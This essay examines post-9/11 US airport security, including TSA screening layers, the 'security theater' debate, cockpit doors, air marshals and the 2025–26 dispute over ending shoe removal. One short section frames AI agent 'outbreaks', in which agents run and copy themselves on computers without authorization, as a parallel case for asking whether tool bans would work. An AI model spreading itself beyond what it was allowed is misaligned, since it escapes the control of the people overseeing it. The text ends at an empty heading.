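# Post-9/11 airport screening as security theater, and whether bans on AI agent tools would repeat it

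## Airport security before and after 9/11, and the charge of security theater

Airport security is the set of checks that governments and airlines use to keep weapons, bombs and dangerous people off aircraft. In the United States most of this work falls to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a federal agency Congress created ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On that day nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. The attacks killed almost 3,000 people.

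Other plots against aircraft followed, and the government usually responded with a measure aimed at the method used. It began screening shoes after a bomb in a shoe, restricted liquids after a plot to use liquid explosives, and added body scanners after a bomb under a passenger's clothes. Critics call much of this security theater, a phrase from the American cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier for measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safer. The TSA and some aviation specialists reject the description. Part of the disagreement arises because the phrase covers two different complaints.

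### Screening on 10 September 2001

Before the attacks, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the security rules and the airlines carried them out, mostly by hiring private security companies. *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement from January 2004, describes this arrangement. Passengers walked through a metal detector set to detect guns and large knives, while an operator used an X-ray machine to view the shapes inside their carry-on bags. Anyone who passed could go to the gates, with or without a ticket. Friends and family could wait until boarding to say goodbye (TSA, 2021).

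Before 9/11, passengers could carry knives with blades under four inches into the cabin. The 9/11 Commission Report gives the FAA's three reasons: the agency did not consider such knives menacing, most local laws allowed people to carry them, and finding them would have required far more sensitive metal detectors. A 1993 proposal to ban all knives had failed because small blades were hard to detect and the extra false alarms would have slowed the checkpoints. Officials had therefore deliberately accepted a looser rule to keep lines shorter, and a screener who found a three-inch blade would normally hand it back.

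Accounts differ on whether passengers could carry box cutters, the tool most people associate with the hijackings, before 9/11. TSA's *Aviation Security*, an undated before-and-after comparison, lists them among the items allowed before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission staff found that the airlines' checkpoint guide, which the FAA had approved, barred box cutters but allowed pocket utility knives, and gave screeners no help in telling the two apart. An FAA spokeswoman quoted by CBS News explained the discrepancy by saying that keeping box cutters off planes was an industry requirement, not a government order.

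The FAA counted seven successive layers of security that an attack had to get past, from intelligence to passenger resistance, and the checkpoint was one of them. Few of the others offered much protection against a hijacking. The FAA's no-fly list held 12 names, according to the 9/11 Commission; the FAA assigned none of the country's 33 air marshals to domestic flights; and crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers, on the assumption that hijackers wanted to negotiate. Officials worried more about bombs in baggage than about hijackings. A decade without a hijacking or bombing of an American airliner had also reassured them, although government auditors had reported for twenty years that screeners missed weapons. The Commission's staff concluded that in practice the hijackers had to beat only one layer, the checkpoint.

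The staff also wrote that most features of the old system had developed in response to specific incidents, so the practice of responding to the last attack predates the TSA.

### The TSA and its twenty layers

Congress agreed within weeks that the government should take over airport screening, but the two chambers disagreed about who should do it. The Senate wanted federal agents under the Attorney General, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*. The House voted for a new agency in the Department of Transportation whose uniformed officers would supervise screeners, who could work for contractors. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 19 November 2001, combined the House's agency with the Senate's federal workforce. Bush said the screeners would be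 well-trained citizens whom the head of the agency could discipline or remove. He also described new requirements for screening checked baggage and a one-year deadline for the whole transition. The agency moved to the new Department of Homeland Security in March 2003, according to TSA's *Our History*.

The TSA is now a very large operation. It screened about 17.8 million travelers in the seven days around Thanksgiving 2026, according to Newsroom America's *TSA Screens Record 17.8 Million Thanksgiving Travelers* (2026). Its busiest day so far was 30 November 2025, when it screened 3,134,613 people. It had about 65,000 employees in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *TSA proposes over 8,000 job cuts to Congress in new budget*.

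The administration has asked Congress for $11.7 billion for the TSA in fiscal year 2027, or $6.1 billion after passenger fees and other collections, according to *A Review of the Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Mullin and Edgar, 2026). The request would also cut 8,385 positions, leaving 53,199, and move smaller airports to private screening companies. This would only partly restore the system of 2001, because the government would pay the contractors and the TSA would set their standards. Before the attacks, airlines paid for screening and had every reason to keep the cost down. Even Schneier, who scorns the checkpoint, prefers federal screeners to poorly paid contractors. He objects to what the screeners have to do, as he told Rahmanan (2026) for the *Newsweek* article *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*.

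The TSA has long described its work as a set of layers, "20 integrated components" in the words of its *Inside Look*. In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller listed all twenty, fourteen before boarding and six in the air. The fourteen begin far from any airport, with intelligence, border control, a joint terrorism task force and the no-fly list. Next come the vetting of crews and random screening of employees. At the airport itself there are patrol teams, dogs, officers who watch for suspicious behavior, document checkers, checkpoint officers, the screening of checked bags, inspectors and bomb specialists. The six in-flight layers are air marshals, armed pilots, trained crew, other law enforcement officers on board, the hardened cockpit door and, finally, the passengers.

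The TSA argues that each layer of security alone can stop an attack and that together their value multiplies. A layer's disruption rate is the chance that it stops an attack that reaches it. If three layers each have a disruption rate of one half, and they succeed or fail independently, an attack gets past all three one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½).

The multiplication depends on two conditions. First, each layer must apply to the attacker's method. A machine that examines checked bags has a disruption rate of zero against a hijacker who checks none. Second, the layers must not share a weakness, because several layers undermined by the same mistaken assumption behave like a single layer. The system of 2001 met neither condition, so its seven layers on paper worked as one in practice. A count of twenty layers alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard an attack would be.

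### Through a checkpoint

Screening begins before passengers reach the airport, when a program named Secure Flight compares the names on bookings with government watch lists. According to TSA's *Aviation Security*, federal law requires the agency to screen every bag on a commercial flight. Checked bags usually go through a computed tomography (CT) scanner, which uses the same technique as hospital CT scanners to build a three-dimensional X-ray image. Software then searches the image for explosives.

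The first stop at the checkpoint is the document check. A reader tests whether the identity card is genuine, and an officer or a camera compares the traveler with the photograph. Some members of PreCheck, the program that gives vetted travelers quicker screening, can now opt for a facial comparison through a phone app without taking out the card, according to a June 2026 notice carried by Newsroom America. The document check is meant to catch someone on a list or someone using another person's name, and it cannot find a weapon.

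Next the traveler's belongings go onto a conveyor belt. At various times, travelers have had to take off their belts and shoes and take out laptops and any liquid in a container of more than 3.4 ounces. The bags then pass through an X-ray machine, either one that takes images from two angles or a tomography scanner like those used for checked luggage. Officers look for guns, blades, explosives and other prohibited items.

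Travelers walk through a metal detector or stand in a body scanner. The metal detector responds only to metal, while the scanner, which the TSA calls advanced imaging technology, shows objects of any material under clothing.

Most people then collect their things and leave the checkpoint. If a machine has raised an alarm, an officer follows up with a hand-held metal detector, a pat-down or a bag search. Officers can also swab hands or luggage for traces of explosive, examine bottles with a liquid scanner or test strips, and check powders with chemicals that change color. The agency calls the area beyond the checkpoint the sterile area, and visitors without a ticket can no longer simply walk in.

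TSA's before-and-after document lists the equipment used in 2001. Nearly every machine the agency has added since then screens for explosives, although the hijackers used blades.

### Two charges under one name

Schneier first used "security theater" in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003), where he wrote that some countermeasures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" (quoted in Popik, *Security Theater*). In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), he defined it more fully as measures that make the public feel safer "without doing anything to actually improve their security." He gave the example of the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after the attacks with no bullets in their guns. Taken literally, this definition excludes any measure that does even a little good. Most people who use the phrase also apply it to measures that do very little, and this looser sense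 is more useful for airports, where hardly any rule achieves exactly nothing. The label is not always a criticism, since Schneier acknowledges in *In Praise of Security Theater* that reassurance has some value when people are more afraid than the facts warrant.

The unloaded guns illustrate one charge, that a measure fails at its intended task. Investigators can check this directly by having undercover staff try to carry simulated weapons or bombs past screeners. Rahmanan cites a 2019 government audit which found that, as of September 2018, the agency had not formally resolved nine weaknesses from earlier undercover testing. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation in Denver who defends the checkpoint, replied in the same article that old results are a poor guide to present equipment, and called for newer tests. Both sides therefore accept covert tests as evidence. If the charge is true, better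 machines or training could fix the problem.

The other charge, that a measure works only against a method the next attacker need not use, has no such cure. The ban on cigarette lighters is the clearest example. After a failed shoe bombing, the TSA confiscated lighters for two years, until its chief, Kip Hawley, ended the practice in August 2007. *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong*, a profile of Schneier from that year, recounts the episode. Hawley objected that other ways to ignite a bomb remained, including matches, so even a flawless search for lighters would have protected nobody. "Taking lighters away is security theater," he said, borrowing the phrase from Schneier, his best-known critic.

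Schneier argues that rules copying the last attack are "only effective if we happen to guess what the next terrorists are planning." He prefers investigation, intelligence and emergency response, which do not depend on that guess. A method-specific rule forbids one object or technique, while a method-independent measure works against many. The difference is a matter of degree, since a locked cockpit door hinders a hijacker with any weapon but does nothing about a bomb in the cabin.

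People who treat the two charges as one tend to argue about different things. When asked to defend its record, the agency told Rahmanan that its officers find thousands of prohibited items a year, including a knife in a toothpaste tube and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter. Those finds are evidence that screeners can detect hidden objects, but not that the owners meant to attack a plane or that a real attacker would have brought a prohibited item. Price's better argument is that screening deters attacks. He points out that attacks nobody attempts leave no trace, and hijackings of American carriers did fall steeply after universal screening began in 1973.

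Schneier's version of the second charge also depends on the word "minor." He writes that the goal should not be merely to force terrorists into a "minor" change of tactics or targets, but the change may not be minor. Substitution, an attacker's move to another method, target or place when one is blocked, can leave him just as dangerous as before, in which case the rule has achieved nothing. It can also push him toward something harder to build, more likely to misfire or easier for the police to notice, in which case even a narrow ban is partly justified. Testing at checkpoints cannot show which of these happens, because that depends on how attackers respond to an obstacle.

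### The question for AI agents

The same two charges could apply to a ban on AI agent tools. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task through many steps by using software, accounts and the internet. Its tools are the software and access that let it act, such as a browser, a command line, a cloud account or an agent framework, which is the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. An outbreak means AI agents running and copying themselves on computers without anyone's authorization. After a first outbreak, a government might well ban the tools those agents had used, much as the TSA once banned lighters. The ban could fail because nobody can enforce it, or it could be fully enforced and the agents in the next outbreak could still use other tools.

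## The 2001 hijackings: cockpit doors, air marshals and the knife ban

Once aboard, the 11 September hijackers needed weapons to overpower a few people at the front of the cabin, a way through the cockpit door, and a crew that would not fight them for the aircraft. The government later banned the weapons, strengthened cockpit doors and put far more air marshals on flights. Crews and passengers had already begun to respond differently to hijackers during the attacks.

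### What the hijackers exploited

The main weapons were small knives. Purchase records and phone calls from the aircraft suggest the blades were under four inches, according to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *The Four Flights*. Callers mentioned knives on all four flights but box cutters on only one, American 77. The Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored* reported that investigators thought most of the hijackers had carried folding utility knives, which the rules allowed. Callers from at least two flights also reported Mace or pepper spray, which the rules already prohibited and which the hijackers used to drive passengers away from the cockpit.

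The checkpoints' metal detectors were set to find guns and large knives, so they were unlikely to catch any of this. A camera at Dulles airport near Washington recorded two of the hijackers each setting off two detectors, according to *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report. Screeners checked each man with a hand-held detector and let him through without finding out what had set off the alarms. An expert who reviewed the tape for the Commission called the screeners' work "marginal at best."

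FAA rules required crews to keep the cockpit door closed and locked in flight, but a strong man could force it, and keys were widely available. Nobody knows how the hijackers got in. They may have broken the door, taken a key from a flight attendant or lured the pilots out.

Crews cooperated with hijackers because their training followed the Common Strategy, which the FAA had developed with the airlines and the FBI in the early 1980s. Its advice was not to try to overpower hijackers, to land as soon as possible and to play for time, and in some circumstances crews could let a hijacker into the cockpit. This advice, which assumed that hijackers wanted to live, was sensible on the evidence then available. The longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. Stewart and Mueller point out that only months earlier, three Chechens had seized a Russian airliner and had it flown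 to Saudi Arabia, where local forces overcame them with almost no loss of life.

The hijackers exploited that assumption. On American 11, one of them announced, "Everything will be okay," and warned passengers that any move would endanger the plane. People in the rear cabin thought someone in first class had fallen ill.

### United 93 and the end of cooperation

American 11 hit the World Trade Center at 8:46. By 8:59 passengers on United 175 were talking about storming the cockpit, one of them told his mother by phone, but their plane crashed four minutes later. United 93 had left Newark late, and its hijackers did not attack until 9:28. Its passengers learned by phone what had happened to the other aircraft, and at 9:57 they rushed the cockpit. The hijackers crashed the plane into a Pennsylvania field at 10:03, about twenty minutes' flying time from Washington.

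Passengers on United 93 revolted 71 minutes after the first crash, ending the policy of cooperation with hijackers. The hijackers already held the controls, so the revolt came too late to save the forty passengers and crew, but it saved the people at the target.

Patrick Smith, an airline pilot who writes about flying, bases his case against the checkpoint on this change. A Congressional Research Service (2004) summary of the Commission's findings lists the policy of compliance as one of several weaknesses, along with lax rules on small knives and the lack of marshals and reinforced doors. Smith thinks compliance was the weakness that mattered. "What they actually exploited was a weakness in our mindset," he wrote in 2007, in a passage that Stewart and Mueller quote at length. He argues that the choice of weapon hardly mattered because the plan depended on a kind of surprise that works only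 once. A hijacker today would face a cabin full of frightened people who expect to die if they sit still. Smith therefore considers the 2001 plan all but useless to terrorists, who cannot risk a plan that will probably fail.

Schneier largely agrees, though he also credits the strengthened cockpit door. He has suggested that a hijacking might still succeed, for example, if the attackers outnumbered the passengers on a nearly empty plane or if one of them persuaded everyone that she was an air marshal.

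Since 2001 passengers and crew have repeatedly fought back, as Smith expects. In May 2003 a man with two wooden stakes, an aerosol can and a lighter tried to reach the cockpit of a Qantas flight in Australia. He stabbed two flight attendants before crew and passengers restrained him. Passengers and crew also stopped the shoe bomber of 2001 and the underwear bomber of 2009, so resistance offers some protection against bombs as well as hijackers.

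All these attackers acted alone, however. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, discuss a harder case from a study by RTCA, a body that advises the FAA on technical standards. In that case, a team of trained, armed and athletic attackers rushes the cockpit when a pilot opens the door. They might need only seconds, too little time for passengers to understand what is happening, let alone organize, so RTCA gave passenger resistance no weight in that scenario. Stewart and Mueller doubt that such capable terrorists are common, but the objection does limit Smith's argument, because passengers can be relied on to fight back only if the door delays the attackers long enough.

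### The ban on blades

Within days of the attacks, the FAA banned knives of any length from the cabin, and the TSA has kept the ban, except for plastic and round-bladed table knives. The ban would have stopped the 2001 hijackers only if screeners had found the knives and the hijackers had had nothing else to use, and neither was likely. The hijackers got the Mace or pepper spray into the cabin although the rules forbade it, and the screeners at Dulles failed to identify what had set off the alarm even with the owner in front of them. Attackers can also use other objects, as the man on the Qantas flight did when he injured two people with pieces of wood. The 2001 hijackers also claimed to have bombs on three of the four flights, and they could have made that threat without carrying anything.

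Better screening can reduce the first problem but not the second. The remaining argument for the ban is that it protects people in the cabin. A hijacker who cannot reach the controls can still kill a flight attendant, and a knife makes that easier. This is a reasonable ground for a rule about weapons on board, but it has little to do with preventing another 11 September, and the TSA has not applied it consistently. The agency has allowed scissors with blades up to four inches since 2005, but it abandoned a 2013 plan to allow small knives again.

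### The hardened door

In January 2002, the FAA issued a standard for cockpit doors that could resist small-arms fire and forced entry. It gave airlines until 9 April 2003 to fit them to more than 6,000 aircraft. Foreign airlines flying to the United States had to do the same. The FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023) traces the requirements to international standards from March 1997, four years before the attacks.

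A hardened cockpit door works even without warning of an attack. According to the FAA, nobody has breached a flight deck since 11 September 2001. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because few people have made a serious attempt and passengers stopped some of those who did. In 2013, Stewart and Mueller assumed a disruption rate of 75% for the door. They chose this figure by judgment and set it deliberately low because the door is sometimes open.

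Pilots open the cockpit door to use the lavatory, collect meals or change places on long flights. Since 2007 the FAA has required crews to check the area outside before unlocking the door, and to follow an approved procedure for opening it. A flight attendant often blocks the aisle with a galley cart. In RTCA's trials, crew members who stood in the way without additional equipment did not hold off trained attackers well enough. If attackers get inside, the door becomes a danger because they can lock it behind them.

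### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings Airbus flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit at cruising altitude. His co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. The captain called, knocked and finally tried to break the door down, but it held, as its designers had intended. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had acted deliberately.

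The door had a keypad that let crew enter in an emergency, such as when both pilots were unconscious. Someone inside the cockpit could override it, in case a hijacker forced the code out of a flight attendant. Any such lock leaves somebody with the final decision, and after 2001 regulators gave it to whoever was in the cockpit. They had some warning of the risk in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people.

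Three days after the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep two crew members in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant taking the place of any pilot who left. In 2016 it relaxed this advice and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017. Critics had pointed out that swapping a pilot for a flight attendant means more traffic through the door, and that a hijacker has his best chance when the door is open.

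American airlines already followed a two-person requirement before the crash, and still do. It has a similar drawback on small aircraft. A plane with 50 seats or fewer may carry a single flight attendant, and when she takes the absent pilot's place in the cockpit, the only crew member in the cabin is the pilot who stepped out. The flight attendants' union raised this with the FAA and asked for a second attendant. The agency declined, arguing that such aircraft had long operated safely with one attendant and that a second barrier would protect the open door.

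### The secondary barrier

That barrier is a lightweight gate between the cabin and the cockpit door. Crew members close it before they open the door and fold it away afterwards. It has to delay an intruder for at least five seconds, long enough for someone to shut and lock the door. It must also let the crew see into the cabin and stop anyone from reaching through to the door, according to Airways' *ALPA Urges FAA to Require Secondary Flight Deck Barriers on Existing Aircraft*.

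Some airlines voluntarily fitted secondary barriers in the years after the attacks. Most of those barriers are now gone, and the FAA does not know why. In 2018, Congress gave the agency a year to require them on new airliners. The FAA issued its rule in June 2023, covering aircraft built from late August 2025. It then granted a one-year exemption after airlines complained that it had not yet certified any manufacturer's barrier, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Grants Delay for Secondary Flight Deck Barrier Rule*.

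The exemption ended on 25 August 2026, almost 25 years after the hijackings. New passenger aircraft for American airlines must now have the barrier, with very limited exceptions (Kirby, 2026, *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits*). Horizon Air asked for another year because the barrier certified for its type of regional jet did not fit its own planes, according to Air Data News' *Horizon Air seeks deadline extension for cockpit barrier rule*. The FAA recently refused a request from regional airlines to exempt that type and a sister model.

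The FAA does not require airlines to add barriers to aircraft already in service. The main pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, expects American carriers to receive more than 150 aircraft with barriers by the end of 2026, a few percent of a fleet that numbered about 6,000 in 2013. In its cost estimate, the FAA assumes that the whole fleet will not have barriers until 2047, as new planes replace old ones. The union wants a rule that covers existing planes, and an FAA advisory committee published recommendations on the subject in September 2025.

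On 9 November 2026, a passenger on a United flight from Newark to New Orleans allegedly said he had a bomb and tried to enter the cockpit (Hurley, *Passenger arrested after attempted cockpit breach, bomb threat on flight from Newark*). The plane landed safely and police arrested him. The case shows that people still try to reach the cockpit, but it is weak evidence for the barrier in particular, which matters only if the door is open.

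### Air marshals

An air marshal is an armed federal officer who travels in plain clothes, usually in first class with a view of the cockpit door. The service grew from 33 marshals in 2001 to somewhere between 2,500 and 4,000 by 2013. A marshal can deal with a hijacker no matter what weapon the hijacker has, and the government can move marshals to particular flights at short notice if it has a warning.

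Most flights have no air marshal. Outside estimates put the share with one below 5%. Thomas Quinn, a former director of the service, insisted that it was "more than 5%" of about 28,000 flights a day but would not say how much more. If marshals flew on a random 5% of flights, at least one of four targeted planes would have a marshal about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), and the other planes would usually be unguarded.

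Good intelligence would improve those odds, since the service tries to cover the flights it considers most at risk. But Australia had little intelligence about which flights were in danger, so its marshals ended up being assigned at random or guarding important people. Secrecy may deter some attackers, who cannot know whether a marshal is aboard. Stewart and Mueller suggest that it may also make passengers hesitate to tackle a hijacker because they are waiting for a marshal who is not there.

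By 2013 air marshals had made several dozen arrests, none related to terrorism. Even a well-placed marshal might not react in time if hijackers rushed an open cockpit door. Stewart and Mueller assumed that a marshal on board would almost certainly stop a hijacking, and they doubled the estimated coverage to 10% of flights to allow for marshals being assigned to the riskiest ones. Even with these assumptions, the program would disrupt only 10% of hijackings. Pilots who volunteer to carry guns cover about five times as many flights as marshals do, at a small fraction of the cost.

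### The method and the goal

If the hijackers of 2001 had boarded without blades and relied on a claim to have a bomb, crews following the Common Strategy would still have cooperated, and the plan might well have worked. Even if the airlines had already fitted hardened doors, a pilot following the strategy might have opened one to save a flight attendant the hijackers were threatening to kill. The doors keep hijackers out only if pilots refuse to open them whatever happens in the cabin, and before 11 September pilots had no reason to refuse.

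Smith is therefore right that the change in expectations came first and mattered most, although the door now provides much of the protection. Both make it harder to seize an aircraft, whatever the hijacker carries, and the secondary barrier closes a gap in the same defense. The ban on blades obstructs only one method of seizing an aircraft. Marshals are in principle more like the door than the ban, since a gun works against many weapons, but there are too few of them to protect most flights.

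An attacker who wants only to destroy the aircraft does not need to enter the cockpit, and a marshal in first class is probably too far away to stop him. The readiness of passengers and crew to intervene is the change since the hijackings most likely to work against him.

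## The 2001 shoe bomb and the rule on removing shoes

On 22 December 2001, less than fifteen weeks after 9/11, Richard Reid, a British follower of al-Qaeda, boarded an American Airlines flight from Paris to Miami with homemade bombs hidden in his shoes. He needed only a minute or two unnoticed in his seat to set them off.

People smelled smoke, and a flight attendant found Reid with a lit match. When she came back a few minutes later, he was bent over one of his shoes, trying to light a fuse. He fought her off and bit a colleague who came to help. Passengers held him down and tied him up with belts and headphone cords, and a doctor on board sedated him. The plane landed safely in Boston. Reid later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

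Earlier security checks had come close to stopping Reid. French police questioned him the day before the attempted bombing for so long that he missed his original flight, but they let him go without finding the bombs. A metal detector was no help, so someone would have had to look inside his shoes to find them.

### Why the rule came in 2006

The United States did not generally require travelers to take off their shoes until August 2006, more than four and a half years after Reid's attempt. The rule looks like an immediate reaction to Reid, and Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* at first dated it to 2001, then published a correction. Until 2006, screeners encouraged people to take off their shoes and could give those who declined a more thorough search. The ban on cigarette lighters, another response to Reid, took effect before the shoe rule.

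The TSA justified the new rule by citing "a continuing threat," which does not explain why it acted that year. British police had just broken up a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and the TSA was rewriting its checkpoint rules within days. That plot probably prompted officials to deal with an old weakness in shoe screening at the same time, although the agency may also have had undisclosed intelligence about shoes.

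Many European countries never made shoe removal compulsory. The European Union's common rules require passengers to take off coats and jackets, and let the screener ask for more. Travelers there usually take off their shoes only if an alarm sounds or an officer wants a closer look. This is quicker for almost everyone, but it depends on the alarm or the officer picking out the right person. No shoe bomb is known to have destroyed a flight from Europe since 2001, which is some evidence against the need for a universal rule. Reid boarded in Paris, where a rule for American checkpoints would not have applied.

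The American rule also acquired exceptions. Children 12 and under and people 75 and over could keep their shoes on, according to AARP's *TSA Ends Nearly 20-Year Checkpoint Shoes-Off Mandate*. So could members of PreCheck from 2013, which now costs about $78 for five years. A bomb is no easier to detect in an older passenger's shoe, so the exceptions made sense only if the TSA could judge who was unlikely to attack. They left the rule covering the people the TSA was least sure about.

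### The end of the rule

On 8 July 2025 Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, announced that travelers could keep their shoes on at every American checkpoint, effective immediately. Officers could still ask travelers to remove their shoes during additional screening. Noem argued mainly that security technology "has changed dramatically" and that travelers now passed through several layers of screening. She also wanted shorter lines before the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics. Older travelers had another reason to welcome the change, as Emily Nabors of the National Council on Aging told AARP that bending down in a hurry, with nowhere to sit, is a known cause of falls.

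Some of the layers that officials mentioned only check identity, so they could not find a bomb in a shoe or anywhere else. The department's announcement, reproduced in ABQ Sunport's *No More Bare Feet*, listed identity checks and Secure Flight, which checks passengers against watch lists, among the measures that would remain. Noem also pointed to REAL ID, the federal standard for identity cards, which the government had begun enforcing at airports that May.

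The safety of the change therefore depended mainly on the machines. "We've evaluated the equipment that every airport has," Noem said, adding that the department was "fully confident" in the new policy (Michigan Public, 2025). *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening* (Ali, 2025) pointed out that the machines differ from one airport to another. Noem's assurance thus had to hold for the weakest of them.

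### The inspector general's warning

Investigators working for Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general whose office audits the department's agencies, had been covertly testing airport checkpoints. On 26 August 2025, seven weeks after the announcement, he sent Noem an urgent warning about one finding, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*. Officials call such a warning a Seven-Day Letter because the law gives the head of an agency seven days to pass it on to Congress. Inspectors general seldom send one.

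The public learned what the finding was only in February 2026, when the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the classified report, reported that some of the TSA's full-body scanners cannot scan shoes. Some retellings exaggerated the problem, including the Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*, which said it affected "most" of the scanners. The Journal wrote that most passengers go through such scanners, according to the sentence quoted in Raw Story's *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy*. The number of machines with the weakness, their locations and the testers' success rate remain secret.

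Even so, the old rule would have hidden the problem. When travelers took off their shoes, the shoes went through the X-ray machine with the bags, so it made little difference whether the body scanner could examine them. Once travelers kept their shoes on, those using an affected scanner could walk through without any machine examining their shoes, unless an officer chose to look more closely.

Noem's department responded by classifying a key finding as Top Secret and, in a memorandum of 18 September 2025, limiting access to 13 people, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. In a letter to Noem, Cuffari listed them as three members of Congress, seven employees of the department, two of his own staff and one person in the Executive Office of the President. Nobody in the TSA's leadership was on the list, and sharing the finding more widely required Noem's written permission.

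Some secrecy was reasonable, because a description of an unrepaired weakness would help an attacker. But the people who run the checkpoints needed to know about the weakness, because they would have to repair it. Cuffari asked the department to lift the restriction so that his auditors could discuss the finding with the TSA, but by his account it did not.

Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November 2025, after the department missed the deadline for comments on the draft. The TSA then had 90 days, until 30 January 2026, to state whether it agreed and what it planned to do. It missed that deadline. Cuffari's office sent letters in December, February and March asking for a response, but CBS News found that the office had not received one.

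According to Duckworth's letter to Ha Nguyen McNeill, then the TSA's acting head, McNeill told Congress under oath that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings and recommendations. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which left out the agency's leadership. McNeill may have read a version without the restricted finding, or someone may have given her access later. In either case, her agreement was not the formal response that the law required.

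Members of both parties complained about the secrecy. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, arranged a classified briefing on the tests in 2025 and invited Cuffari, who declined because he believed the department's memorandum barred him from attending. In *Prepared Opening Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*, Grassley (2026) added that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had tried to review the matter at his request but could not obtain the report.

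### The department's denial

Noem responded at Grassley's hearing on 3 March 2026 that the department had already carried out all of the inspector general's recommendations and that the report contained "flawed data." She also said that Cuffari could brief members of Congress if he followed the rules for classified documents. The next day Cuffari wrote to McNeill that neither the department nor the TSA had given him any written or oral information about steps to carry out the recommendations, and he asked for the documents.

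Spokespeople for the department and the TSA went further and called the report misleading, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. They said that careful risk assessments, some made under earlier administrations, had supported the change, and that more than 1,000 covert tests had shown airports to be no less safe. A thousand tests would be impressive evidence if many involved shoes and screeners caught nearly all the test items, but the total doesn't show whether either is true.

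Noem's criticism of the report's data conflicts with McNeill's testimony that she agreed with the findings, although an official can dispute a report's data and still adopt its recommendations. Noem also weakened her original case for ending the shoe rule. When Grassley asked whether a $1 billion program of airport security upgrades was connected with the report, she replied that the money was necessary because more than a decade had passed since the last significant upgrade at checkpoints, according to Grassley's office. Eight months earlier, she had justified ending the rule by saying that checkpoint technology had greatly improved. She may have had different machines in mind, but she did not explain.

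The argument over shoes was part of a wider quarrel. On 2 March Cuffari complained to the leaders of several congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work, in a letter that Peters (2026) made public as an attachment. His complaints included the TSA's refusal to let his auditors search the Secure Flight database directly. The department's chief lawyer had suggested that Cuffari's office was inclined to go on fishing expeditions. Each side therefore had reasons to present the tests in a way that favored it. But Cuffari was well placed to know whether he had received a response, which is a much simpler question.

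### Duckworth's demand and the months since

Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, wrote to McNeill on 3 April 2026 demanding that the TSA bring back the rule at once and keep it until the agency had fixed the problem and the inspector general had confirmed the fix with new tests. WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026) describes her as the first lawmaker to call directly for a reversal. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, had called in February for Noem to leave office and for the TSA to explain whether it had closed the gap, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Endangering Nation’s Aviation Security* (2026).

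Duckworth pointed out that Reid's bombs could have killed all 197 passengers and the crew. She also accused Noem of ending the rule "likely without meaningful consultation with TSA," which contradicts the department's account of careful assessments, but she offered no direct evidence. Her letter also attributes a sentence about Noem's policy creating a new vulnerability to the inspector general, but the wording is the Journal's.

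By then President Trump had announced Noem's removal, on 5 March, and Markwayne Mullin replaced her later that month. David Cummins took over as head of the TSA in August, according to Runway Girl Network's *David Cummins confirmed as new TSA Administrator* (2026). At his Senate hearing on 16 July, he said the agency did not have to choose between security and a pleasant checkpoint. *TSA Nominee Cummins Hearing Focused on Personnel, Privatization, and Technology* (2026), a summary of the hearing by the airport executives' association AAAE, covers staffing, private screening and new equipment but does not mention shoes, though senators may still have raised the subject.

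Cummins testified that the TSA had lost about a tenth of its workforce, including some 2,400 screening officers who left during two government shutdowns. That loss would affect any repair. If a scanner cannot examine shoes, the obvious substitute is an officer who swabs or inspects them by hand.

The TSA has since shown more interest in relaxing rules than in restoring them. On the 25th anniversary of the attacks, Hirasuna (2026) reported in *TSA considers easing some airport security rules 25 years after 9/11* that new programs and equipment could allow the agency to ease other rules from the same period. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that it has reinstated shoe removal. It may have repaired or replaced the weak scanners, or answered Cuffari privately, but the secrecy around the finding makes either hard for outsiders to confirm.

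### A real gap and no known attack

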